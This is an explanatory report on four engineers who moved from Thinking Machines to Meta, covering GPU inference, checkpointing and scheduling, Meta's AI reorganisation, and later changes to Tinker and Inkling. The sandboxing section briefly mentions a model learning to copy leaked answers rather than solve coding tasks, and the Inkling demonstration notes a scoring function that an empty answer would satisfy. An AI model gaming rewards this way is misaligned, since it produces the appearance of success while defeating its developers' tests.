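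Batch invariance doesn't solve this part of the problem. According to the Thinking Machines study, another type of GPU or another software version can give different numbers. The study also mostly leaves out additions between GPUs, which matter for the largest models on Tinker. A trillion-weight model has to be spread over many GPUs, and when several of them each compute part of a sum, the way they combine the parts affects the rounding. Exact agreement for such a model would require samplers and trainers to combine those parts in the same order, even though the fastest arrangement for sampling is often a poor one for training.

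Moritz and Griggs had in mind a single engine for training and inference in SkyRL tx. Using the same code for both would make the differences easier to control, but that code would still need batch-invariant operations because it would process whole answers at once in training and one token at a time in sampling.

Moritz and Griggs also saw a use for good inference after training ends. If people use a model through the same service that trains it, their requests produce new data, which the service could use to update the model right away. Sampling would then be the product as well as a step in the training loop, and the provider would lose customers if inference were slow.

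### Lu's work at Facebook

The earliest public trace of Lu's work is in 2019 slides for a talk by two Facebook engineers. The engineers, Tulloch and Wasti, credit Lu and three named colleagues, among others, with a program that connected PyTorch, Facebook's software for building AI models, to TVM, a compiler that translates models into instructions for particular hardware. PyTorch models are written in Python, which is easy to use but too flexible to optimize well, so the program converted them into a form that TVM could work on.

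One of the speakers was Andrew Tulloch, who later co-founded Thinking Machines. He and Lu had therefore done related work at the same company at least six years before Thinking Machines' founding team broke up.

The talk was about making models run faster. One of its examples shows why inference engineers pay so much attention to how hardware reads memory. Setting 90 percent of a small matrix's weights to zero, wherever they were, made the calculation 2.3 times as fast. Setting only 80 percent to zero, but in blocks of eight neighboring weights, made it 6.3 times as fast. The second version had twice as many weights left to process, but the processor could read and use them in groups.

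Lu also appears to be a co-author of the 2021 paper by Anderson and colleagues. The paper lists only names and the employer, but the name, company and field all match. He is one of more than a hundred authors, and his name is in the first of two alphabetical groups, with 26 others, which suggests that he was a main contributor. The list doesn't show what each author did, but the most likely guess is that he worked on the software, given his earlier work on compilers.

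The paper describes how Facebook (which became Meta later that year) moved some of its AI models from ordinary processors to special-purpose chips. Over two years, the number of servers it used for inference had grown five to seven times. Language and image models were part of this, but the largest models recommended content to users.

A recommendation model is mostly a set of tables with more than 100 billion numbers. For each request, it looks up a small part of the tables and runs the results through a fairly small neural network with tens of millions of weights. It needs a lot of fast memory but not much arithmetic, somewhat like a language model writing an answer.

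Facebook's engineers designed a system with six small accelerator cards. Each card had 16 GB of memory and used about 13 watts, and the six cards and the switch connecting them used 91 watts in total. Together they had 96 GB of memory, somewhat more than one H100, but only about 3 or 4 percent of its top speed with 16-bit numbers.

The tables didn't fit on one card, so the engineers spread them over all six. Each card also had a copy of the neural network and ran it on a different part of the batch. About a third of each card's cores looked up numbers in the tables while the rest ran the network. This let the system start the lookups for one request before it had finished the previous one.

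Many other gains came from fairly unglamorous changes:

- **Lower precision.** The engineers stored the tables with four or eight bits per number. A recommendation model's error could rise by only 0.02 to 0.05 percent, so they kept the most sensitive calculations, including the network's last layer, at 16 bits.
- **Fixed sizes.** The cards needed to know the length of a text in advance. The engineers prepared several copies of the language model, for example for 32, 64, 128 and 512 tokens, and filled up shorter texts with blanks. A sentence of 33 tokens therefore took up 64 places, and nearly half the work on it was wasted.
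- **Splitting operations.** Dividing large operations among a card's cores made the language model 2.6 times as fast.
- **Batching.** Processing four images at a time instead of one raised the throughput of an image model by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8.
- **One slow step.** In another image model, a simple averaging step took up 44 percent of the running time. A better version reduced its share to 6 percent. If nothing else changed, the whole model became about 1.7 times as fast.

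With the new system, Facebook could run a recommendation model that needed five times as much calculation as its existing ones and still answer in time. For language models the factor was six, and for image models it was fifteen. Because these figures compare models, they show what became practical more than how much faster the chips were. According to the paper, ordinary processors were still useful for many other models.

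The engineers also wanted to avoid depending on one chip maker. Most makers supply their own closed compiler, which turns a model into instructions for their chips. Facebook ran its open-source compiler, Glow, before the maker's. Glow did the general optimization and decided how to divide the model among the cards, and the maker's compiler did only the last part. Facebook could then reuse most of its work with another company's chips.

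To check the cards' arithmetic, Facebook's engineers wrote their own version of each operation and required its results to match the card's to the last bit. They reported that the operations gave the same result whichever procedure the software chose for an input's shape. This is very close to the batch invariance that He and his colleagues had to create for GPUs four years later in the nondeterminism study. The team Lu worked with in 2021 was familiar with the problem, though this doesn't show that he brought the idea to Thinking Machines.

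The last paper from this period is *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, which presents recommendation models with a trillion weights. These models treat a person's past actions as a sequence and predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Variable-Length Semantic IDs for Recommender Systems* (2026) cites it as a 2024 conference paper and lists Lu as the eleventh of twelve authors. The paper came from Meta, so Lu probably worked there until about 2023. It doesn't establish a more precise date for his departure, because researchers often leave a company before their last paper appears.

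### OpenAI and Thinking Machines

Most of the founding team of Thinking Machines came from OpenAI, but there is much less evidence that Lu did than there is for some of his colleagues. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists many people who worked on GPT-4o, including Murati, Schulman, Zoph, Weng, Metz, Schoenholz, Tulloch and Christian Gibson, as well as a Josh Gross who is very likely the engineer behind Tinker. Lu is not on the list. The card names the leaders of the inference work and a separate group for inference computing, so someone who had worked on running GPT-4o would probably appear. Lu could still have worked on another model at OpenAI, or joined after GPT-4o was finished.

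The evidence that Lu was on the founding team is Business Insider's count, because the company's home page no longer lists the early team. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab still said on that page that infrastructure quality was a top priority because researchers' productivity depends heavily on it. It also named PyTorch among the projects its staff had helped create. Lu, who had connected PyTorch to a compiler and helped run Facebook's largest models, was an obvious hire for infrastructure work.

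What Lu did at Thinking Machines is not public. The nondeterminism study lists only Horace He and the company as authors, and listing the company doesn't mean that every inference engineer there took part. Tinker needed people who could build fast samplers, pass new adapters to them and keep them working for many users at once. Lu had the right experience for all of this, but nothing published connects him with any of it. He may equally have worked on Inkling, the company's own language model, which came out about three months after the news of his move to Meta.

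## Mark Jen and Tianyi Zhang

Mark Jen and Tianyi Zhang left even less of a public record at Thinking Machines than Gross and Lu did. Press reports from April 2026 describe Jen as a founding member and a veteran software engineer who had previously worked at Meta. They describe Zhang as an AI researcher known for academic papers, and don't list Zhang as a founding member. The reports don't describe what either of them did at Thinking Machines.

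### Mark Jen

Goldman's article on the company's launch names eight team members, but not Jen. He may be among the former Meta staff it mentions without naming. No known talk, paper or public code shows what he built at Thinking Machines.

Like Gross, Jen returned to Meta in 2026. The reports don't give the dates or subject of his earlier work there, so it isn't clear whether he rejoined former colleagues or started on something new.

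"Veteran software engineer" could fit someone who worked on Tinker, the company's computing clusters, tools for its researchers, or all three in turn. The company's job advertisements describe what such work involves and the kind of engineer it wanted to hire, but they don't describe Jen's own job.

### What infrastructure engineers do at Thinking Machines

In July 2025 Thinking Machines Lab was looking for infrastructure engineers with deep experience in load balancing, automatic scaling, monitoring, and systems that keep working when parts fail. By May 2026 it had divided the work into narrower jobs. The job board InferenceJobs listed openings in supercomputing, training systems, reinforcement-learning systems, inference, numerics, kernels (the small programs that carry out a GPU's calculations), and infrastructure for Tinker. About half of the 20 job titles listed were for infrastructure.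 Most of these offered $350,000 to $475,000 a year, the same as the research jobs.

InferenceJobs also lists the software the company uses. Kubernetes starts programs across many machines and restarts them if they stop. PyTorch runs the models, and Spark processes large datasets. Rust is a programming language that prevents many common memory errors and is used to write fast software.

**Scheduling** means deciding which machines run which jobs. Suppose a cluster has four machines with eight GPUs each, and four small jobs need two GPUs apiece. If the scheduler puts one job on each machine, 24 GPUs are free, but a large run that needs two whole machines can't start. If it puts all four jobs on one machine, three machines are free and the run can begin.

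Large runs can also block each other. If two runs each need three of the four machines, and the scheduler gives two to each, both wait forever. The scheduler therefore has to give a run all its machines at once or none. Tinker avoids some of these problems because a new training run joins a worker pool that is already running, but someone still has to decide how many machines each base model gets as demand changes.

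Recovering from breakdowns becomes more important as a cluster grows. If each machine breaks down once in 1,000 days on average, a cluster of 1,000 machines has about one breakdown a day. A training run that uses all of them in lockstep stops at each breakdown. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the run's current state, so that it can resume from the latest one.

Saving too often wastes time, and so does saving too rarely. If a save takes C minutes, breakdowns are M minutes apart on average, and the run saves every T minutes, the share of time lost is roughly

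C/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work the run has to repeat, since a breakdown comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is lowest when T = √(2CM), a rule that John Young published in 1974. With two-minute saves and one breakdown a day, the best interval is about 76 minutes:

| Time between saves | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
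|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20.0% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| 76 minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 12 hours | 0.3% | 25.0% | 25.3% |

The table excludes restart time. If an engineer takes four hours to find and replace the broken machine by hand, the run loses another 17 percent of the day. Software that does the same in ten minutes reduces the loss to 0.7 percent. Once the saving interval is reasonable, automatic recovery saves far more time than adjusting the interval further.

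LoRA leaves much less data to save. For the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model that Mind Lab tested, an adapter takes up about 1/31 as much space as the full model. If the saving time falls in proportion, the best interval between saves drops from 76 minutes to 14, and the total loss from 5.3 percent to just under 1 percent. On a shared service, however, a broken machine interrupts every run in its worker pool. Thinking Machines hasn't published how it deals with this.

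Monitoring catches problems that don't stop a run. When machines work in lockstep, they all wait for the slowest. If one machine out of a hundred drops to 80 percent of its normal speed, every step takes 25 percent longer, but no error message appears.

**Load balancing and automatic scaling** matter most for sampling, where the number of requests can change quickly. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, vary randomly in length, and go through a single server one at a time. If the server is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average request length. If requests average 10 seconds, the average wait is 40 seconds when the server is busy 80 percent of the time, and 190 seconds at 95 percent. Real samplers have different waiting times because they handle many requests together, but their waits also rise steeply as spare capacity runs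 out.

Adding machines shortens the queue, but a new machine can't serve requests until it has loaded the model. The 2,000 GB of weights in Kimi K2.6 would take more than three minutes to load at 10 GB per second, and a short burst of requests might be over by then. The engineers have to add machines before they need them or let some requests wait.

Dividing requests evenly among the samplers isn't always best either. If one sampler already has a long prompt's keys and values in its cache, it can start on another answer to that prompt right away, while an idle sampler would have to process the whole prompt first. A good load balancer has to account for both the wait in each queue and the time spent processing a prompt again.

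Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, says Tinker manages scheduling, synchronization and recovery so that GPUs stay busy, which matches Thinking Machines' own description. Contrary Research also links the saving in computation to reproducible experiments. That link is more doubtful, because sharing batches with other users can change how numbers are rounded. Controlling these differences is probably part of the numerics job, which Thinking Machines was still advertising in September 2026.

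### Tools for researchers

Infrastructure engineers also build software that customers never see. *Careers at Thinking Machines Lab*, a job page run by the investor Andreessen Horowitz, listed 48 openings in September 2026, including engineering jobs in research tools, the platform that evaluates models, and "sandboxing".

A sandbox is an environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks needs many sandboxes, because the only reliable way to score a model's code is usually to run it. Suppose one training step uses 64 problems with 16 answers each, and each answer takes 30 seconds to test. Testing all 1,024 answers one at a time would take about eight and a half hours, while testing them in 256 sandboxes at once would take two minutes.

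The sandboxes also have to be secure. A model's code may accidentally delete files or fill up the memory, and if it can read the file with the correct answers, the model may learn to copy them instead of solving the problem. Tinker's users supply their own environments, so the sandboxing job may have more to do with the company's own models than with Tinker.

Two of the September openings were specifically for Tinker, one on its platform, paying $350,000 to $475,000, and one on the product, starting at $300,000. a16z gives only the titles, but "platform" normally means the systems that run a service, and "product" the parts that customers use. The company was also looking for several site reliability engineers, who keep a service running and deal with failures. None of the 20 titles on the May list was for site reliability, although other engineers may have been doing that work then.

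Another advertisement, on the job site Jobs Radar, was for a "developer productivity engineer" to improve how the company writes its own software. The engineer would focus mainly on AI tools and coding agents, and would work with the platform, security and product teams. It makes sense to involve the security team because a coding agent needs access to the company's code, and someone has to decide what else it may read or change.

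### Tianyi Zhang

No public page links a particular Tianyi Zhang's papers to Thinking Machines, so it isn't possible to say which papers the researcher who went to Meta wrote. The computer-science publication database dblp has 16 numbered profiles for people with that name, and other papers may belong to researchers who don't have a numbered profile yet.

The profile belongs to a co-author of BERTScore, a widely used method for scoring a computer-written text by its similarity to a human-written one. dblp links this researcher to Cornell University and the company ASAPP but not to Thinking Machines. The list of papers ends in 2021, so it doesn't show where the researcher worked in the four years before Thinking Machines existed. AlpacaEval, a 2023 test of chatbots, also has a co-author named Tianyi Zhang, but the profile doesn't include it. The BERTScore co-author could be the person Meta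 hired, but being a well-known researcher with the right name is very weak evidence.

Another candidate works on making models smaller and faster. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Hariri and colleagues, 2025) presented a way to compress language models without changing their output. This Zhang is easy to confuse with the one at Thinking Machines because such work would be useful to a company that runs very large models for its customers.

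But this Zhang's career history makes the match unlikely. According to Zhang's website, this researcher finished a doctorate at Rice University in August 2025. That same month, the software company Workato bought xMAD.ai, a startup this Zhang had co-founded, to launch Workato's first AI research lab. In April 2026, when the news about Meta came out, the website mentioned neither Thinking Machines nor Meta. Researchers often neglect their websites, so this doesn't completely rule out a short stay at Thinking Machines, but nothing points to one.

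The Tianyi Zhang who worked at Thinking Machines could also have contributed to its published research without being named, since the company sometimes credits itself instead of listing every author, as it did in the nondeterminism study.

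## The four engineers' roles at Meta Superintelligence Labs

Joshua Gross leads engineering teams at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to press reports from April 2026. The reports don't name the teams or his manager, and they give no title or team for Mark Jen, Yinghai Lu or Tianyi Zhang. There is much better evidence about Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, two Thinking Machines co-founders who joined the same division.

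### What the press reports about each job

The Next Web wrote that Gross leads engineering teams within the division, while Infinity Compliance, citing his LinkedIn profile, places him on the engineering leadership team of the whole company. The first version is more likely, because engineers often write "engineering leadership" on LinkedIn to mean that they manage people, and a reporter could easily have taken the phrase to mean a particular team.

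If Gross leads several teams, as The Next Web reported, he probably manages other managers and writes less code than he did at Thinking Machines. Both descriptions date from April, about a month after he started, so they may be out of date.

Even the division is less certain for the other three, Jen, Lu and Zhang. The best guess is Meta Superintelligence Labs, because Tulloch, Gross and Metz all went there. But Meta also needs experienced engineers elsewhere, for instance to run the recommendation models that Lu worked on when the company was still called Facebook.

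### The division they joined

Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs with an internal memo, which Fortune (2025) obtained and reported on 30 June 2025. The division combined Meta's large-model teams, its AI product teams and its long-standing basic research laboratory, FAIR, with a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang, who led the whole division, had joined that month as part of a deal in which Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in his company, Scale AI.

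Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, was to set the new lab's research agenda, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Zuckerberg said Zhao would work directly with him and Wang.

By August 2025 the division had four groups. Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* gives their names, and The Next Web describes their work and names three of the people in charge:

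| Group | Work | Head in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Large language models | Alexandr Wang |
| FAIR | Basic research | Not given |
| Products and Applied Research | AI products | Nat Friedman, former chief executive of GitHub |
| MSL Infra | Computing infrastructure | Aparna Ramani |

Meta also broke up AGI Foundations, the team behind its Llama models, after Llama 4 got a lukewarm reception. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs in FAIR and its AI infrastructure units. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, left in November after the company asked him to report to Wang.

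Meta was cutting its infrastructure staff in October, but by the following spring it was hiring infrastructure and inference engineers from Thinking Machines. It probably wanted these engineers in particular, or at least their kind of experience. It could evidently afford more people, since it planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026.

According to Albergotti, TBD Lab was still at the center of Meta's AI work in September 2026, with Wang in charge. The other three groups may have changed, though in April 2026 The Next Web still described them as they had been the previous August.

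### Where the four might fit

TBD Lab and MSL Infra are the groups most likely to use Gross's experience with Tinker. Like Tinker's customers, researchers who train large models inside a company run many experiments on shared GPUs, so they need much the same help.

However, some of Tinker's design would not be useful at Meta. A company training its own flagship model has the resources to change all the weights, but doing so rules out sharing a base model as Tinker's users do. LoRA could still make small experiments cheaper. Gross's experience with scheduling and interface design would be useful with either method.

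Lu specializes in inference, which is useful in at least three of the four groups, so his experience doesn't show which team he is on. The products group needs fast answers for users, TBD Lab needs to generate huge numbers of answers during reinforcement learning, and the infrastructure group runs the machines for both.

Jen, a software engineer, could fit in any of the groups. Zhang, a researcher, would fit TBD Lab or FAIR. TBD Lab seems a little more likely, since Meta had recently cut jobs at FAIR and was concentrating its model development under Wang.

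All these matches are guesses based on the four engineers' past work. Employers often hire good engineers to do something new, and a person who has just changed companies may want a different kind of job.

### What they could have worked on

Meta uses the name Muse for several things. Muse Spark is a language model that it released on 8 April 2026. In September it launched an AI agent called simply Muse, and in October it introduced another model, Muse Wonder. Since Gross's profile gives only the month he joined, the time he had to work on each one is a range:

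| Release | Date in 2026 | Time since Gross joined Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | 8 to 38 days |
| Muse agent | 8 September | 161 to 191 days |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | 195 to 225 days |

The starting dates of Jen, Lu and Zhang aren't public, though news of their moves was out by about 19 April.

Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called the model a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar investment in AI. Companies usually spend months training and testing a large model, so Gross can have contributed very little to Muse Spark's training. The same is true of the other three unless they joined well before the news came out.

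Lu arrived too late to help train Muse Spark, but engineers can keep improving how a model runs long after its release, and he would be a natural choice for that work. By late April, Muse Spark was answering requests in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. If an inference engineer enabled each GPU to handle 20 percent more of those requests, Meta could serve the same number of people with about 17 percent fewer GPUs.

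Muse Spark is a closed model, unlike Meta's earlier Llama models, so Thinking Machines can't download it and add it to Tinker. The Next Web reported in April that TBD Lab was developing another model, code-named Avocado, which had done worse than Google's Gemini in some of Meta's own tests. New engineers could have joined that project in time to affect the result, but the article doesn't connect any of the four with it.

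Their work is more likely to be in the September agent. With a user's permission, the agent can send emails and shop online, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story. An agent like this takes many steps to finish one task, so good inference is especially valuable.

Suppose buying a pair of shoes takes 20 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens, such as the text of a web page. If the server caches the keys and values from earlier steps, the model processes 20,000 tokens of input in total. If the server discards them, the model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on up to 20,000 at the last, for a total of 210,000. But the cache takes up GPU memory while the server waits for the user to approve a purchase, which may take several minutes. Engineers have to decide how long to keep each user's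 cache and where to move it in the meantime.

Training an agent also requires sandboxes. A model still learning to send email shouldn't have access to real inboxes, so engineers build imitation mailboxes and shops for it. Jen or Gross could plausibly have done this sort of infrastructure work at Meta.

None of the press accounts of the Muse releases mentions any of the four, so they can't be credited with a particular part. A contributor list like the one OpenAI published for GPT-4o would be much better evidence. If Meta published one for Muse Wonder that listed Lu under inference, it would show more about his job at Meta than any of the reports on his move.

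### The offer Tulloch turned down

Tulloch's case is the best-known move from Thinking Machines to Meta, but many accounts get the money wrong. He had already spent 11 years at Meta before he left for OpenAI in 2023. His website says that he helped train GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 there, according to The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. He then co-founded Thinking Machines. (Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* leaves out OpenAI and has him going straight from Meta to the startup.)

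After Meta failed to buy Thinking Machines, Zuckerberg tried to hire more than a dozen of its engineers, according to Calcalist. Tulloch was one of them. Meta had done the same with another startup, Safe Superintelligence, hiring its co-founder Daniel Gross after failing to buy the company. The names of the other engineers Zuckerberg approached at Thinking Machines aren't public. If Joshua Gross, Jen or Lu was among them, that person had probably turned Meta down at least once before accepting.

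The Wall Street Journal valued the offer to Tulloch at about $1 billion, or up to $1.5 billion over at least six years with the highest bonuses and exceptional gains in Meta's share price. Axios points out that Meta's offers often consist mainly of stock, so much of their value could disappear if the shares fell.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the reports of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous". He may have meant that the offer was much smaller, or objected to counting future share-price gains as part of it. Tulloch had not accepted the offer when Axios published its article on 6 August 2025.

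Tulloch joined Meta two months later. NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* reported that the terms were undisclosed, and The Next Web wrote in September 2026 that nobody had revealed the final sum. It could have been higher or lower than the first offer. Waiting may have improved his bargaining position, but he may also have changed his mind for reasons unrelated to money.

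Several articles nevertheless mistake the rejected offer for Tulloch's pay. The Next Web, for example, wrote in April that he had left with a package reportedly worth $1.5 billion. It suggested that this might be the most expensive hire in the history of the technology industry, and that Meta had been willing to spend more on individual members of the team than on the whole company. Tulloch's actual pay is unknown, so it can't support either claim.

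Comparing the $1.5 billion for one co-founder with the about $1 billion Meta reportedly offered for all of Thinking Machines is misleading for another reason. The larger figure depended on six years of work and on everything going well, while a purchase price is normally fixed when the parties agree on the deal.

Calcalist contradicts itself, first saying that Meta hired Tulloch with the reported package and later that he turned it down. It also dates the Journal's report of the offer to October 2025, although Axios had already discussed that report in August. Infinity Compliance wrongly says Meta hired him in August. Both probably confused the month when the offer became public with the month when he joined.

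Even if Tulloch had accepted the original offer, he could hardly have collected $1.5 billion before he left in September 2026, after about 11 months at Meta. Equal payments over six years would have given him about $230 million by then. Some of Meta's packages pay out faster at the start. Axios, citing the New York Times, says the researcher Matt Deitke could receive up to $100 million of a $250 million package in his first year. At that rate, Tulloch would have earned $600 million in his first year, but only if he had completed it and received the full value of the stock.

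### Tulloch's work and departure

Tulloch worked in TBD Lab. According to The Next Web, his website described his job there as "working on superintelligence", which is too broad to identify his projects. The reports on his departure don't describe what he built either. He had been at Meta for about six months when Muse Spark came out, so he is much more likely than the four later hires to have contributed to it.

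Tulloch's presence at Meta may also help explain why others followed him. He and Lu had done related work at Facebook by 2019, and he knew the small founding team at Thinking Machines, so he was well placed to recommend people to Meta. There is no direct evidence that he did, and Gross and Jen would have had their own contacts from working at Meta before.

On 9 September 2026, Tulloch told his colleagues that he was leaving. He didn't tell them where he was going, according to 凤凰网. Albergotti, who first reported the news, citing a person briefed on the matter, wrote that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, which it had done the day before. This suggests that he was involved in the launch or that Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity just before it. Albergotti could not establish why Tulloch left.

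Accounts also differ on what Meta launched that week. Albergotti describes a new family of open-source models and an assistant, while the other accounts mention only the agent. If the models were open, Meta had partly reversed its decision to keep Muse Spark closed.

A day after Albergotti's report, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, said that Tulloch was going to Anthropic. Neither Meta nor Anthropic had confirmed this when The Next Web wrote about it, and his website still listed him at TBD Lab. His departure from Meta is more certain, because two news organizations reported it and he had told his colleagues.

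### Luke Metz's arrival

Metz left Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with Barret Zoph and Sam Schoenholz, then stayed about seven months before moving to Meta. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, said that hiring the three had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

Fried reported on 24 August that Metz was starting at Meta Superintelligence Labs that week and would report to Wang. No report gives this much detail about Gross's place in the division. Reporting to Wang makes TBD Lab the most likely group for Metz, but not a certain one, since Wang heads all of Meta's AI efforts.

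Metz and Tulloch, who co-founded Thinking Machines, were colleagues at Meta for little more than two weeks before Tulloch announced his departure. Zoph, who had left OpenAI in the same month as Metz, went to Google. 凤凰网 therefore calls Tulloch the third Thinking Machines co-founder to announce a departure in recent weeks. All three had already left Thinking Machines for other employers, so these moves didn't reduce its staff further.

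### Whether the four are still at Meta

The September articles about Tulloch mention several other researchers who had recently changed jobs, but not Gross, Jen, Lu or Zhang. This is slight evidence that the four were still at Meta, because a reporter writing about Thinking Machines alumni leaving Meta would have had reason to mention any others who had left.

The lack of reported departures is only slight evidence that the four are still at Meta, because the press pays much less attention to them than to Tulloch. Even Gross, the best known of the four, had been at Meta for weeks before Business Insider reported his move. If Jen or Zhang left quietly, the news might not come out for months, if ever. The last reports that place any of the four at Meta date from April 2026.

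## Tinker after the engineers left

Tinker kept growing after Gross, Jen, Lu and Zhang went to Meta. By late November 2026 it offered larger models, new training methods and four models that Thinking Machines had built itself. Most of the evidence comes from the company, which has more reason to announce releases than delays.

### Staff and computing power

Thinking Machines had 29 people at launch. Shopifreaks reported a staff of roughly 130 in mid-April 2026, and a week later TechCrunch's *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain* reported around 140. The four people who went to Meta were about 3 percent of the company.

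TechCrunch also reviewed LinkedIn profiles and found that Thinking Machines had hired more people from Meta than from any other employer. The best known is Soumith Chintala, who co-founded PyTorch, spent 11 years at Meta and took over from Zoph as chief technology officer. Piotr Dollár co-authored the paper on Segment Anything, a Meta system that outlines the objects in an image. Weiyao Wang joined in April after eight years at Meta, where he worked on similar vision systems. Other hires came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Waymo and Cognition.

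Not all of these hires could fill the vacant jobs. Dollár's and Wang's known work would help the company build models that analyze images, but it has little to do with keeping a shared GPU service running. Chintala's background is much closer to what Gross, Jen and Lu did. LinkedIn profiles rarely show who works on which product, so the number of new hires who went to Tinker is unknown.

Rafailov, who also says he helped build Tinker, moved to Google DeepMind rather than Meta. If he and Gross have both described their work accurately, Tinker has lost at least two of the people who built its first version.

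The company gained a lot of computing power that spring. It announced a deal with Nvidia in March. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reports that the deal included work on making the company's products run better on Nvidia's chips. In April the company signed a cloud contract with Google worth billions of dollars, and TechCrunch described it as one of the first startups to run on Nvidia's GB300 chips. More staff and more chips would have helped Tinker regardless of who had left, so the effect of the departures is hard to isolate.

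### Changes to the service

On 15 October 2026, Thinking Machines Lab reviewed Tinker's first year. Tinker now shifts GPUs between models as demand changes, so a user can send tens of thousands of requests at once without getting stuck in a queue. The company sped up its GPU kernels, including some specific to LoRA. It moved Tinker to newer GPUs twice without downtime, and it can install updates without pausing training runs. It also reports far fewer infrastructure errors.

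The review gives no error rates or waiting times to back this up, and in November the manual still warned of long waits at busy times. The review doesn't date these improvements, and about half of the year it covers came before the four left, so Gross or Lu could have done some of the work.

Tinker's first customers were mostly AI researchers, but companies followed over the year, and they wanted speed, security and a way to run their finished models. Thinking Machines added single sign-on, permission levels, a log of who did what, and private network connections. It says customers have trained models that beat the leading general-purpose ones at financial judgment, hardware design and several other tasks, though the company chose those examples. It hasn't published Tinker's customer count or revenue, so outsiders can't tell how fast demand grew.

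It also says that it passed on its savings through price cuts. In the Thinking Machines price list, for example, Qwen3.8-27B costs the same to train and sample as Qwen3.6-27B, an older model of the same size, but reading its prompts costs 62 percent less.

Two new training tools almost certainly came out after the four engineers had left, since Thinking Machines Lab's *What's new* lists them just below November's releases. One of them, StableReinforce, is a loss function for reinforcement learning. It is meant to keep a run stable when the sampler's results differ from the trainer's, as they did when the reward collapsed in the company's 2025 experiment. Solving this problem requires a good understanding of inference, so the company evidently still had people with that expertise after Lu left. But StableReinforce was still an early test version, and the evidence that it works comes from the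 company's own tests.

The other tool is Dimuon, the optimizer that Tinker offers alongside Adam. In the company's tests, it reached a lower loss in fewer steps in supervised learning and did about as well as Adam in reinforcement learning. It needs a learning rate 10 to 100 times as high as Adam's, so a user who switches optimizers without raising the rate will probably conclude, wrongly, that Dimuon doesn't work.

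Tinker's choice of models changed almost completely. On 12 June Thinking Machines removed every Llama model and most of the older Qwen models, according to its *Model Deprecations*. It also removed Kimi K2 Thinking and the two Qwen3-VL models, which it had added exactly six months earlier, on 12 December. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so a customer whose model is removed has to run the old adapter somewhere else or train a new one. The company says that regularly removing models keeps the remaining ones fast. November's price list still included three models marked as retiring on 23 October, so either the company missed that date or it hadn't updated the page.

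The most demanding addition was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 5,600 GB, enough to fill the memory of 40 H200 GPUs before training starts. The largest model on Tinker when Gross left had a trillion weights.

### The Inkling models

Thinking Machines released Inkling, the first model of its own, on 15 July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion weights, of which it uses 41 billion for each token. The company trained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Willison (2026) notes in *Inkling* that the model has an Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell it, but he found its documentation much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

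The company acknowledges in the announcement that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed." In the company's own results, Inkling correctly answered 29.7 percent of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, without tools. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 40.1 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3 percent.

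The company instead presented Inkling as a good base for customization. It accepts several kinds of input, lets the user set how long it thinks before answering, and was available for fine-tuning on Tinker from the first day, at half price for a limited time. *Mira Murati’s real AI bet isn’t Inkling, it’s Tinker* interprets the admission the same way, treating Inkling as a way to attract customers to Tinker, which is the business. That interpretation fits the facts well, but a company whose first model trails its rivals would also have good reason to emphasize something other than rank.

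As a demonstration, the company had Inkling fine-tune itself on Tinker to write without the letter "e". The model wrote the training job, ran 96 training steps and tested the result, all in about 27 minutes. Its scoring function gave 10 points to any answer without an "e" and 0 to any other, so an empty answer would have got full marks. The demonstration shows that the model can operate Tinker, but it is weak evidence that the model can design a good training run.

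Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling-Small, a smaller version of Inkling, on 30 July. According to the lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the smaller model has 276 billion weights, 12 billion of them active, and performs about as well as Inkling. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling-Small scored 40 and Inkling 41 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks.

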